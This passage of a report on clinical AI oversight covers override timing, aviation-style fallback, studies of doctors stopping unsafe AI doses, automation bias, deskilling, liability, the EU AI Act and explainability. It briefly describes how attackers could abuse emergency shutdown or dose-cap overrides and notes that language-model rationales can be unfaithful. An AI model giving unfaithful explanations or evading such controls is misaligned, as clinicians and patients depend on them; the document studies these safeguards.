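Suppose the system wrongly raises the noradrenaline, and the patient's blood pressure will become dangerous after six minutes. An alarm sounds after two minutes, and the nurse reaches the bed a minute later. She spends two minutes working out whether the problem is the sensor, the pump or the patient. She then restores the old dose, and the extra drug takes another two minutes to wear off. Correcting the error has taken seven minutes, one minute too long.

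Even if the nurse decided a minute faster, she would still have no margin. It would be better for the pump to return to the last confirmed dose automatically when the alarm sounds. The whole process would then take four minutes, two for detection and two for the drug to wear off, and the nurse could look for the cause afterwards.

The hospital should use slow response times in this calculation, because a nurse who usually arrives within a minute may need five if she is helping to turn another patient. Failures that set off no alarm are more dangerous, because staff will notice them only if somebody happens to look.

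Aviation has long experience with this problem. *Flight rules for clinical AI* (Ong, Merle and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2013 crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214 in San Francisco. The pilots were relying on an automatic throttle to control the aircraft's speed and did not realise that they had set it up wrongly. They could have taken manual control at any time, but they noticed too late that the aircraft had become too slow to fly.

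Pilots record altitude, fuel and time to destination at regular intervals and compare them with the flight plan so that they detect problems quickly. A nurse could similarly write down the blood pressure she expects in an hour and then check it against the monitor.

### Stepping down when understanding is lost

One of the "golden rules" for pilots is to understand at all times what the automation is doing. If they lose track, they reduce the level of automation step by step, or turn it off and fly manually, until they understand the situation again. Ong and colleagues compare this with closed-loop anaesthesia, in which a machine adjusts the drugs and the anaesthetist switches to manual mode if the patient's measurements drift outside the expected range.

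The vasopressor system could have three levels: automatic adjustment, recommendations that a nurse must confirm, and manual control. A nurse who cannot tell why the dose keeps rising would move the system down one level without first having to prove that it is wrong, which saves time. But the manufacturer has to build the middle level, because with only an on-off switch the nurse must choose between relying on a system she does not understand and doing everything herself.

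The comparison with aviation is imperfect. An airliner has two trained pilots at the controls, whereas the nurse may be at another bed. Aircraft systems also have explicit operating limits, such as a maximum crosswind for automatic landing. Ong and colleagues consider it an open question whether engineers can give language models comparably clear limits, so a doctor using one may not know when to rely on it less.

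### Emergency access as a way in for attackers

Emergency controls have to be quick to use, so they usually have fewer checks on who is using them. An attacker who gained access to a manufacturer's remote off-switch could force every hospital that uses the system into manual care at the same time. An attacker who gained a doctor's authority to exceed a dose cap could cause an overdose.

Designers can reduce the risk of an intruder misusing the controls by separating the power to stop the system from the power to exceed a limit. A bedside stop button on a drug pump needs no password if it can only switch the pump to its fallback, because an intruder would have to be in the room and could do only limited harm. Raising a dose above a hard cap should require a login and a second person. A remote shutdown could require two authorised people and alert every affected ward.

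Having to enter a password also delays a nurse who needs to take over from the system while a patient's blood pressure is collapsing. Hospitals could provide emergency accounts that work immediately, record every action and trigger a review the next day.

### How often doctors stop unsafe recommendations

All of these controls depend on people noticing that something is wrong. The team that had checked the AI Clinician for unsafe doses later tested how often doctors notice. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) put 38 intensive care doctors, one at a time, in a simulated ward with a patient mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart, an AI screen and a researcher playing the nurse.

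Each doctor treated six patients with sepsis, for a total of 228 trials. They first chose their own doses of fluid and vasopressor, then saw the AI's recommendation and chose again. They also said whether they would stop the recommended dose if a machine were about to give it automatically. This question was meant to distinguish recommendations that doctors thought were dangerous from those they merely disagreed with. The researchers had written all the recommendations themselves and made 76 of them unsafe, with far too much or too little of one or both treatments.

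| | Unsafe recommendations | Safe recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Number of trials | 76 | 152 |
| Doctor would stop it | 83% (95% confidence interval 75–91%) | 29% (21–37%) |
| Doctor would stop it or asked for senior help | 92% (86–98%) | Not reported |

The study's abstract compares a figure of 92% for unsafe recommendations with 29% for safe ones, which makes the doctors look better at telling the two apart than they were. The 92% includes requests for senior help, but the 29% does not. Doctors asked for senior help in 36% of trials with a safe recommendation, so the comparable figure must be at least 36%.

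Junior doctors asked for senior help in 70% of cases, compared with 28% for doctors with at least five years of intensive care experience. Counting such a request as a successful stop assumes that a senior colleague is available and rejects the dose.

In half of the unsafe cases, the nurse then tried up to three times, following a script, to change the doctor's mind. Two junior doctors who had wanted to stop the dose agreed to let it go ahead. Two cases are too few to estimate how often this would happen on a real ward, but they show that colleagues can talk a doctor out of a correct override.

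A doctor can block the AI's recommended dose and still be influenced by it, prescribing a dose closer to the AI's than the one they first chose. Doctors changed their own prescription in 46% of all trials after seeing the AI's. Their vasopressor doses moved by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after unsafe advice and 0.01 after safe advice. Much of that difference arose because the unsafe doses were further from what the doctors had chosen.

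### What this means for 1,000 recommendations

Suppose an AI makes 1,000 dose recommendations, 20 of them unsafe, and doctors respond as they did in the simulation.

| | Stopped | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 17 | 3 | 20 |
| Safe | 284 | 696 | 980 |
| Total | 301 | 699 | 1,000 |

Without the doctors, all 20 unsafe recommendations would reach patients. About three get past them, or about two if every request for senior help also prevents the dose. The confidence interval for the 83% gives a range of roughly two to five getting through.

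Doctors also stop 284 safe recommendations, so only about one stop in 18 prevents an unsafe dose. If each needless stop takes two minutes, together they take more than nine hours. The patients receive the doctor's own dose instead, which may not harm them. But if the AI's doses are better than the doctors', which is the reason for buying it, those patients lose the benefit.

Three features of the simulation make these figures uncertain, and the first two probably make doctors look better at catching errors than they would be in practice.

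The unsafe doses were extreme, and Festor and colleagues accept that this may have inflated the share that doctors stopped (83%). The problem is greater in a hospital that also has dose caps, because the caps would block the most extreme doses before any doctor saw them. The remaining unsafe doses would be harder for doctors to recognise, so a hospital cannot add the 83% to the protection its caps provide.

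The doctors were under no time pressure. The researchers allowed about seven minutes per patient, and the doctors had no other patients to look after. On a real ward, a doctor may have to judge a recommendation during a phone call about another patient.

Finally, a third of the recommendations were unsafe. Doctors who have just seen one dangerous dose are likely to look for another. If the system were wrong only once in 50 recommendations, they might stop looking after the first few weeks. Doctors who trusted the system more would probably stop fewer safe doses too, so both the 83% and the 29% could fall. The researchers had also told the doctors that nobody had yet tested the AI in a prospective study, which gave the doctors another reason to be suspicious.

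The doctors did have the advantage of committing to a dose before they saw the AI's, so they could compare the two. A hospital could copy this procedure.

### Automation bias in other studies

Clinicians do much worse when the error is less obvious. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms using suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

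The AI's suggestions were wrong almost as often in this study as in the intensive care simulation, so the frequency of errors alone does not explain why the radiologists did so much worse. A more likely reason is that a slightly wrong category on a mammogram is harder to notice than a massive overdose. More experienced radiologists did better, but even the most experienced group gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

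A missing warning can also mislead readers. Sánchez describes a 2026 study in which ten NHS breast-screening readers interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. Their median sensitivity for cancers the AI missed fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. The study was small and contained an unusually high share of AI errors, but it shows a limit of any override. When the AI marks nothing, the reader has no output to reject and has to find the cancer without a prompt.

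A clinician has no reason to override a system that agrees with her. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* (Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that between 5% and 30% of clinical decisions could be "false confirmation" errors, in which the AI wrongly confirms what the clinician already thought. The rate depends on how accurate the clinician and the AI are.

### Doctors who use language models

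Training does not remove automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations for half the doctors and left the recommendations unchanged for the rest.

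The doctors with correct advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with the flawed advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Doctors with correct advice named the correct diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those with the flawed advice. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the doctors in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

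These scores are averages over all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the flawed advice had no effect on the other three, the unadjusted difference of 11.6 points works out to about 23 points in the cases with errors.

The trial does not measure how much harm the AI did compared with no AI. The comparison group had correct advice, which probably raised its scores, so part of the difference may come from lacking good advice rather than from receiving bad advice. Sánchez also points out that every doctor in the trial had taken the course. The result shows that trained doctors can still be misled, but not whether untrained doctors would have done worse.

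Qazi and colleagues then tested a way to reduce automation bias in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026). They gave 72 doctors six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, and a traffic light with a numerical rating for each recommendation. Each rating was the average of ratings from three language models of different families. Doctors who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher than those who did not (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

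This is one of the few measures against automation bias with evidence from a randomised trial, although the study is still a preprint. It may work less well in practice because the researchers planted the errors, and other models may detect planted errors more easily than mistakes they share with ChatGPT.

Evidence from real consultations is more reassuring, but narrower. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial of PreA, a chatbot that helps prepare patients for a specialist. The researchers did hardly better than chance when they tried to tell from doctors' notes whether the chatbot had been involved, and they found no significant differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. The doctors evidently were not copying the chatbot's assessments wholesale, but similar notes do not show whether they would have caught a dangerous mistake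 by the chatbot.

### Skills that the fallback depends on

An override helps little if the person taking over can no longer do the work well. The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can develop into bowel cancer.

In a 2025 study that Sánchez describes, Budzyń and colleagues looked at 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI at four Polish centres. In the three months before the centres introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months afterwards, the figure for examinations without the AI was 22.4%, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

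The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors or patients at random, so the patients may have differed or something else may have changed at the centres. Three months is also too short to show whether a loss lasts.

A newer and larger study did not find the same effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 examinations before they had the AI, while they used it, and after the researchers removed it. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

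| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped only the less experienced doctors, and neither group did significantly worse after losing it. This makes it less likely that a few months with AI erode skill, but does not rule it out. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval for the odds ratio extended down to 0.76, which corresponds to a fall in detection rate from 28.3% to about 23%, so a loss almost as large as the Polish one is still possible. Their detection rate also did not rise while they had the AI, so they may never have relied on it. Some of the less experienced doctors performed very few examinations in the last phase, one only 14.

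Hospitals can practise the fallback before they have a final answer. Pilots regularly fly by hand when conditions are easy, and the EU requires them to spend 48 hours in simulators every three years. Ong and colleagues propose a minimum amount of practice without AI for clinicians, simulations in which the AI fails, and "surprise breaks" from it. These proposals are based on experience in aviation, not on trials in hospitals. Surprise breaks also carry a risk, so a hospital would want to start with simulated patients or with cases that a second reader will check.

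### The clinician as a safeguard

Keeping a clinician "in the loop" means that AI outputs take effect only after a person has reviewed them. The argument for this is that the clinician can have information the system lacks. For example, she can see that a patient looks better than the monitor readings indicate, or that the sensor is in the wrong place. In the simulation, doctors removed most of the unsafe doses, even though they had no special training in how this AI fails.

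The Swedish MASAI trial, which Sánchez summarises, also provides good evidence that clinicians and AI can work well together on a large scale. More than 105,000 women had their mammograms read either by two radiologists or with AI support, with a clinician still responsible for the decision. AI support raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and reduced the reading workload by 44%. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The trial did not measure how often radiologists corrected the AI, so it is stronger evidence for clinicians and AI working together than for clinicians' ability to override the AI.

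Other results suggest that clinicians reviewing a good system's advice can do worse than the system alone. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 doctors scored 76% on difficult cases with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Some doctors may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, although the trial did not test this. A rule that the clinician always decides protects patients from the AI's mistakes, but it also leaves the clinician's own mistakes uncorrected.

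*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026) objects that this arrangement shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors who are already short of time and attention. In its example, a doctor judges a thyroid nodule on ultrasound to be a harmless cyst, but the AI marks it as highly suspicious. Accepting the AI's output may lead to an unnecessary biopsy, but it is easier and safer for the doctor, even when the output is wrong. If she overrides it, she has to document her reasons and reassure the patient, and she may be liable if the nodule turns out to be cancer.

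Mansi and Riedl interviewed ten doctors about an imaginary system that recommends drug doses for *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025). Some worried that they or their colleagues would default to the AI's decision in a busy hospital. Mansi and Riedl also note that doctors who expect to be held liable for rejecting the AI may hesitate to do so, while doctors who expect to be liable whatever they do may ignore it entirely.

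British law leaves much about liability for clinical AI unsettled. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the NHS in England, advises that clinicians who use AI in treatment owe the patient a duty of care whether or not the product's maker is also liable. Its indemnity schemes cover negligence claims on their usual terms, so an NHS doctor would not normally pay the compensation personally. The Medical Protection Society, which defends doctors in legal disputes, argues that doctors should not automatically bear liability when a tool made by someone else contributes to the harm, according to eWeek's *UK Doctors Could Face Claims Over NHS AI Errors*. The government told Pulse, a magazine for general practitioners, that it would review the society's recommendations.

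*doctors bots and the buck*, a legal commentary on Mondaq, suggests that the people who buy the tool for a hospital may also owe patients and doctors a duty to assess and monitor it. But there is no body of case law on negligence and medical AI yet, so it is uncertain how a court would treat the doctor in the thyroid example.

Professional regulators can still act against the doctor personally. According to HSJ, a magazine for health service managers, the General Medical Council received eight complaints about doctors' alleged misuse of AI in 2025 and six more in the first half of 2026. Two of the eight led to an investigation. These numbers are tiny, but the possibility of a complaint can influence even doctors who don't expect one.

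### Meaningful human control

The term "meaningful human control" expresses the idea that a person must have real authority over a decision and not merely sign it off. Omeljančiuk and colleagues propose five requirements for it in medicine:

1. Clinical judgement takes priority over the AI's output.
2. Nobody forces clinicians to use automation.
3. People can trace and explain how the AI contributed to a decision.
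4. Patients know that AI is involved.
5. Clinicians keep the authority to decide.

The five requirements are derived from medical ethics, in particular the doctor's commitment to the individual patient, and not from trials. They would rule out a hospital policy that punishes doctors for overriding the AI too often. But none of them covers how much time a doctor has to review each recommendation. A doctor with full authority over 80 recommendations an hour has 45 seconds for each, so her control over most of them will be nominal.

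Sánchez warns against judging clinicians by their override rate alone. A rate close to zero can mean that a doctor accepts the system's output blindly and has only nominal control, or that the system is accurate. A high rate can mean that she reviews the output carefully, or that she is so tired of alerts that she dismisses them all. To tell these apart, a hospital needs to know whether the individual overrides were right.

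### Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, makes human oversight a legal duty for systems that it classes as high-risk. Article 14 applies mainly to the provider, usually the manufacturer, which must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Depending on the risk and the setting, the people in charge must be able to:

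- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

For the vasopressor pump, the last point means a halt that keeps the drug running.

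Article 26 sets out the duties of the deployer, here the hospital. The hospital must follow the system's instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and suspend use and inform the provider if it has reason to think the system presents a risk. If the hospital gives nobody the authority to press the stop button, it may be in breach of its duty even if the manufacturer has met its own by supplying the button.

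Neither article sets a minimum share of errors that the overseer must catch or a maximum time for taking over. Sánchez notes that a person who countersigns a recommendation without examining it can satisfy a formal requirement for a human in the loop. A manufacturer would have a stronger case under Article 14 with results like the 83% from the simulation, preferably from tests with subtler errors and busier doctors.

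Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed these duties. Sánchez, who checked the official text in September, gives the new dates.

| Type of AI system | Original date | Amended date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk uses listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products under other EU safety laws (Annex I), including most AI medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

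Most medical devices that use AI fall into the second group because the EU's Medical Device Regulation already covers them. Annex III lists software that sorts emergency patients by urgency, so the earlier date can apply to a triage tool that is not a medical device. The Act's transparency duties under Article 50, such as telling people that they are talking to a chatbot, have applied since 2 August 2026.

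Until August 2028, a European hospital that installs an AI dosing device has no duty under Article 26 of the EU AI Act to appoint a trained overseer for it, and the manufacturer has no duty under Article 14 to provide a stop button. The Medical Device Regulation still requires the manufacturer to control the device's risks, but the hospital has to decide for itself who may stop the device and who takes over.

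## What explanations add to control

A doctor or nurse with the authority to stop an AI system still has to decide when to do so, and an explanation of the system's output may help. Developers, investigators and patients want explanations for other reasons, and an explanation that helps one of them may be useless to another.

### Five uses

An explanation is faithful if it matches what it is meant to describe. What it should describe depends on who will use it and what they can do next.

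| Use | Who needs it | What it must be faithful to | Control it could trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding faults in development | Developer | The model's behaviour across many patients | Retraining, removing an input or delaying the release |
| Checking one output at the bedside | Nurse or doctor | The data the model used for this patient | Correcting the data and running the model again |
| Deciding whether to override | Doctor | What would have changed this recommendation | Rejecting or changing the dose |
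| Investigating an incident | Safety officer, manufacturer | The software version, settings and data at the time | A new limit, a repair or withdrawal |
| Answering a patient | Clinician | How the clinician and the AI reached the decision | A second opinion or a fresh review by a person |

Developers have the most time to act on what they learn from explanations. Schopp, Starke and Ienca (2025), in *Clinician perspectives on explainability in AI-driven closed-loop neurotechnology*, interviewed 20 clinicians about devices that stimulate the brain and adjust to its signals. One clinician recalled a research project in which a hormone level was important to a model's predictions. The data scientist liked the result, but the clinician considered it nonsense because the hormone level merely indicated that a patient was taking a medicine given only to the very sick. A developer who learns this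 can remove the input before the model is used on any patient.

The nurse whose pressure sensor hangs too high mainly needs to know which reading the model used. "Arterial pressure 50, down from 78 two minutes ago" is enough to prompt her to check the sensor. If the reading is correct, the doctor has the harder task of judging whether the dose suits this patient. A counterfactual explanation, which describes what would have changed the output, may help. Suppose the model recommends a dose of 1.0 at a pressure of 50 but would have recommended only 0.15 at 60. The doctor can then judge whether a ten-point difference in pressure justifies such a large difference in dose.

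An investigator has to reconstruct what happened in an incident. If the manufacturer has since updated the model, an explanation produced by running it again will describe the new version, not the one that caused the harm.

In 2025 the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in Britain, discussed what patients want explained with clinicians, companies and researchers. The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops* reports that most patients want to know in plain language how others made the decisions about their health. A patient who asks why she had a biopsy, for example, probably doesn't want a list of the model's inputs. If her doctor ignored the AI and ordered the biopsy because of a lump found by touch, even a perfect explanation of the model would give her the wrong reason.

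### How four kinds of explanation work

Feature attribution gives each input a share of the credit for an output. The best-known method, SHAP, works out how much the output changes when the model learns the value of an input, and averages this over every order in which it could learn the inputs. Suppose a dosing model recommends 0.1 when it knows nothing particular about a patient, 0.5 when it knows only her low blood pressure, 0.2 when it knows only her high lactate, and 1.0 when it knows both. The contributions are

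pressure: ½ × [(0.5 − 0.1) + (1.0 − 0.2)] = 0.6

lactate: ½ × [(0.2 − 0.1) + (1.0 − 0.5)] = 0.3

The inputs' contributions add up to 0.9, the difference between the starting point and the recommendation. Each contribution is an average over all the orders in which the inputs can be added. Twenty inputs have more than two quintillion possible orders, so software usually estimates the average. The result can mislead because blood pressure contributes 0.6 whether the patient's pressure is really low or the sensor is in the wrong place.

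Another attribution method, LIME, creates many slightly altered copies of the patient's data, runs the model on each, and fits a simple formula to the results, giving more weight to the copies most similar to the original. The alterations are random, so two runs on the same patient can produce different explanations. Alattal, Khoshravan Azar and colleagues therefore ran LIME 20 times on each example they showed to experts convened by the MHRA (*Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices*, 2025).

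A saliency map colours the parts of an image that most affected the model's output. A map that highlights a kidney may reassure a radiologist, but she cannot tell from it whether the model recognised the kidney or responded to something else in the same area, as Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*.

The software can also show similar cases, usually the patients in its training data whose measurements are closest to the current patient's. It can compare patients only on information in the data. For example, a patient who has had a brain haemorrhage may need high blood pressure. If the records don't mention brain haemorrhages, her five closest matches may all be people for whom that blood pressure would be dangerous.

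Language models can give reasons in ordinary sentences, which makes their explanations the easiest to read. But *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, warns that these rationales, as well as saliency maps and feature attribution, can make a system seem more interpretable than it is. The stated reason may have played no part in the answer. Suppose a chatbot advises a patient against ibuprofen "because you take a blood thinner". A developer can test this reason by deleting the blood thinner from the question and asking again. If the advice stays the same, the model did not need that reason to reach it.

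### Does medicine need explanations?

Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 publications on this question and found neither a consensus nor a trend towards one. The best-known case against requiring explanations comes from the philosopher Alex London, in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). His argument runs roughly as follows:

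1. Medicine knows little about many of the causes it deals with, and doctors often use treatments without knowing how they work.
2. Rigorous testing is often a better guide to what works than a theory of why it should work.
3. Using a less accurate tool when a better one is available leads to avoidable illness and death.
4. Hospitals should therefore put tested accuracy before explanation.

The first two premises are hard to dispute. Doctors prescribed lithium for decades without an agreed account of how it works. The strongest reply to London is that trial results carry over to other hospitals less reliably for an AI model than for a drug. A lithium tablet is the same in every hospital, while a model can do badly in a second hospital in the same city because the patients or the scanners differ.

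Blackman and Veerapen answer that a doctor doesn't need an explanation of the output to compare her patient with the people in the training data, and that an explainable model can also fail in a new hospital. They are right, and the reply to London supports local testing and monitoring more than it supports explanations.

London's third premise matters for explainability only if explainable models are less accurate, and whether they are depends on the task. Alattal and colleagues compared three models that predicted heart attacks from 10,000 artificial patient records.

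| Model | How easy to interpret | Sensitivity | Specificity | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Easiest | 78% | 85% | 0.90 |
| Random forest | In between | 83% | 97% | 0.96 |
| Neural network | Hardest | 75% | 85% | 0.80 |

The neural network did worst, so a hospital would have lost nothing by choosing a simpler model. With free text, simpler methods can do worse. OncoFlow, a company in an MHRA pilot, tried to extract clinical facts from hospital reports on breast cancer. According to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Programme Report*, fixed rules that anyone could inspect did poorly, while the best version based on a language model reached 90% accuracy.

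Ghassemi and colleagues make a different argument in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021). They accept that explanations can reveal how a model behaves in general, but they say the user often cannot tell whether an explanation for an individual patient is sensible and has to fall back on intuition. They too would rely on thorough validation.

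Cinà and colleagues reply that this is mainly a problem with images, because a pixel means nothing by itself. Entries in a patient's record, such as body mass index and glucose, have clear meanings, so a clinician can consider whether the ones an explanation highlights are correct and relevant. This is a good reply for data errors, including the case of the nurse with the misplaced sensor.

An explanation can fail to reveal a wrong conclusion drawn from correct data. One artificial patient in the MHRA expert group's cases was over 75, weighed more than 91.8 kilograms, and had a history of atrial fibrillation, kidney disease and stroke. The neural network classified this patient as high risk with 97% confidence, and LIME listed these facts as the reasons. The reasons were clinically valid, but the prediction was wrong. The network also classified another patient correctly with 97% confidence,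 so neither the explanation nor the confidence score would have helped a doctor tell the wrong prediction from the correct one.

Cinà and colleagues also make a positive case for explanations:

1. Clinical trials often include unrepresentative patients, and their results go out of date.
2. Complex AI systems can therefore fail in ways that nobody foresaw, even after a trial.
3. Clinicians who can see the reasons for individual outputs can notice such failures and report them.
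4. Explanations are therefore a useful tool against a loss of control that validation alone cannot prevent.

The argument is weakest in the step from the second premise to the conclusion. If validation is not enough, a hospital needs another safeguard as well, but that could be a dose cap, a deferral rule or regular monitoring, some of which work even when nobody is reading the screen. Adding explanations to these is justified only if the third premise is true, which depends on how clinicians behave.

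The claim became more modest between preprint and publication. The preprint of the same article, *Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2022), called explainable AI "our main tool" against loss of control and said that developers discard the vast majority of models before testing because explanations show them to be implausible. The published version says only that developers may discard models for this reason, which is easier to defend and still a good argument for using explanations in development.

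Blackman and Veerapen reject a general requirement for explanations but find the arguments against autonomous black boxes compelling. Yet a bedside explanation helps least with an autonomous device, because the device acts before anyone has read the explanation. The 20 clinicians whom Schopp and colleagues interviewed seem to have recognised this. Only three asked for formal explanation methods unprompted, while seven stressed clearly defined safety boundaries. One said that engineers need to understand the system to repair it and decide when to retire it.

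### Where doctors look when the advice is unsafe

If explanations help doctors reject bad advice, we might expect doctors to look at them more when the advice is bad. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, tested this with 19 intensive care doctors in a simulated ward, much like the one where doctors stopped 83% of unsafe doses. The doctors wore glasses with one camera facing the room and two facing their eyes.

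As in that simulation, they chose doses both before and after they saw a safe or unsafe recommendation. The screen showed four explanations at the same time:

- similar cases from the training data
- the estimated difference in value between the recommended dose and the alternatives
- predicted mortality
- the importance of each input

The researchers counted fixations, the moments when the eyes rest on one spot.

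| | Safe advice | Unsafe advice |
|---|---|---|
| Whole AI screen | 704 (95% confidence interval 593–814) | 962 (861–1,063) |
| Explanations, on average | 75 (59–90) | 94 (77–111) |

Doctors looked at the screen significantly more when the advice was unsafe, but there was no clear increase in how much they looked at the explanations. Nagendran and colleagues attribute the difference almost entirely to the recommendation itself, which may be a little too strong. If the averages of 75 fixations with safe advice and 94 with unsafe advice are for a single explanation, the four explanations together account for about 76 of the 258 extra fixations.

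The researchers calculated afterwards that the study had too few doctors to detect a significant difference for the explanations, so the result doesn't show that doctors ignore them. Many of the doctors were also fairly junior, with an average of 3.6 years in intensive care. All four explanations appeared together, so the study cannot show how doctors would have used any one of them alone.

The time doctors spend looking at an explanation is also an imperfect measure of whether they use it. A doctor may understand a clear explanation at a glance and stare at a confusing one. The doctors' final vasopressor doses differed from the AI's by an average of 0.30 micrograms per kilogram per minute after unsafe advice and 0.04 after safe advice, so they did not simply adopt the dangerous doses. They may have recognised the danger from the dose alone.

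The most useful finding for hospitals is that doctors' usefulness ratings for each of the four types of explanation did not correlate with how much they had looked at them. Doctors rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 overall, but gave the similar cases only 1.4. A manufacturer that reports only that clinicians found its explanations helpful therefore provides very little evidence of whether they used them.

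### Trials with clinicians

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023) reports an earlier and much larger experiment on whether explanations protect clinicians from a biased model. Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 American hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute breathing failure from written cases. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time.

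| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 |
| Standard model with saliency maps | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with saliency maps | −9.1 |

The biased models relied on misleading signs, for example by favouring pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Explanations have to expose this kind of bias if they are to catch a bad model. The saliency maps should have done so by highlighting irrelevant areas, but they recovered only about two of the 11 lost points, a gain that could have been due to chance.

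Newer results are more encouraging. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), 76 dermatologists diagnosed skin lesions with AI predictions alone and with predictions plus explanations. Their balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 79.9% with predictions alone and 82.7% with explanations. The average gain of 2.8 points was statistically significant. With explanations, 34 dermatologists did better, 20 did worse and 22 did the same.

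The type of explanation may account for some of the difference between the two studies. When an explanation resembles a dermatologist's own reasoning, she can check it against the mole more easily than a radiologist can interpret a coloured patch. The melanoma result shows that explanations improved diagnosis overall. But it combines cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong, so it does not show that explanations helped doctors catch the AI's errors.

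Alattal and colleagues ran a pilot study in which eight clinicians judged ten artificial patients, first alone and then with the neural network's prediction, its confidence and explanations. Trust and accuracy both rose. No clinician saw the prediction without the explanations, so the study cannot separate their effects. It also included only two wrong predictions. Most of the clinicians had classified both patients correctly before seeing the AI's output, so a larger study could measure how often doctors abandon a correct diagnosis after seeing a persuasive explanation. Regulators and other experts who discussed the pilot were concerned about over-reliance.

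*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, found that clinicians' trust matched the AI's competence in 11 of 57 studies. One of the 11 deliberately varied whether the AI's advice was correct, and found that explanations made participants better overall at accepting correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice. But the review also lists that study among three in which people sometimes relied on the AI too much or looked for confirmation of what they already believed. Evidently, the same explanation can improve average performance and still mislead some users.

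A fall in overrides is not evidence that explanations are working. *Enhancing Clinician Trust in AI Diagnostics* reports that clinicians overrode 49.3% of the diagnoses that a language model had labelled moderately transparent and 14.9% of those it gave its highest transparency label. The model assigned these labels itself, based partly on how clear the patient's record was. Clear records probably also led to better diagnoses, so clinicians may have had less reason to override them. Override rates also don't show whether the overrides were right.

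A better test is to give clinicians bad explanations without warning them. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* reports such a test in ten insulin-dosing cases. Researchers shuffled the contributions of the inputs, so that an explanation might credit a patient's glucose with the effect of her weight. Experts then checked that none of the shuffled explanations was plausible. If doctors are just as confident in a dose with a shuffled explanation as with a real one, they are not using the explanation's content.

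Explanations may also help people without medical training. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension*, a study of radiology reports, found that readers who had been wrong on their own moved towards the right answer after seeing the explanation for an AI prediction that was also wrong, apparently because it made them think again. Patients at home might benefit in the same way, but they would still need a clinician to act on what they noticed.

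### What the MHRA and a proposed NHS framework ask for

The MHRA's workshop was part of the AI Airlock, a programme in which the regulator and companies work out how the rules for medical devices should apply to AI. Participants recommended separate criteria for each group of users. Regulators need explanations of how a model behaves across all patients, while clinicians need the reasons for one output. They discussed three ways to provide these:

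- a written statement of how the system works
- a step-by-step account of how it reached a recommendation
- charts from methods such as SHAP

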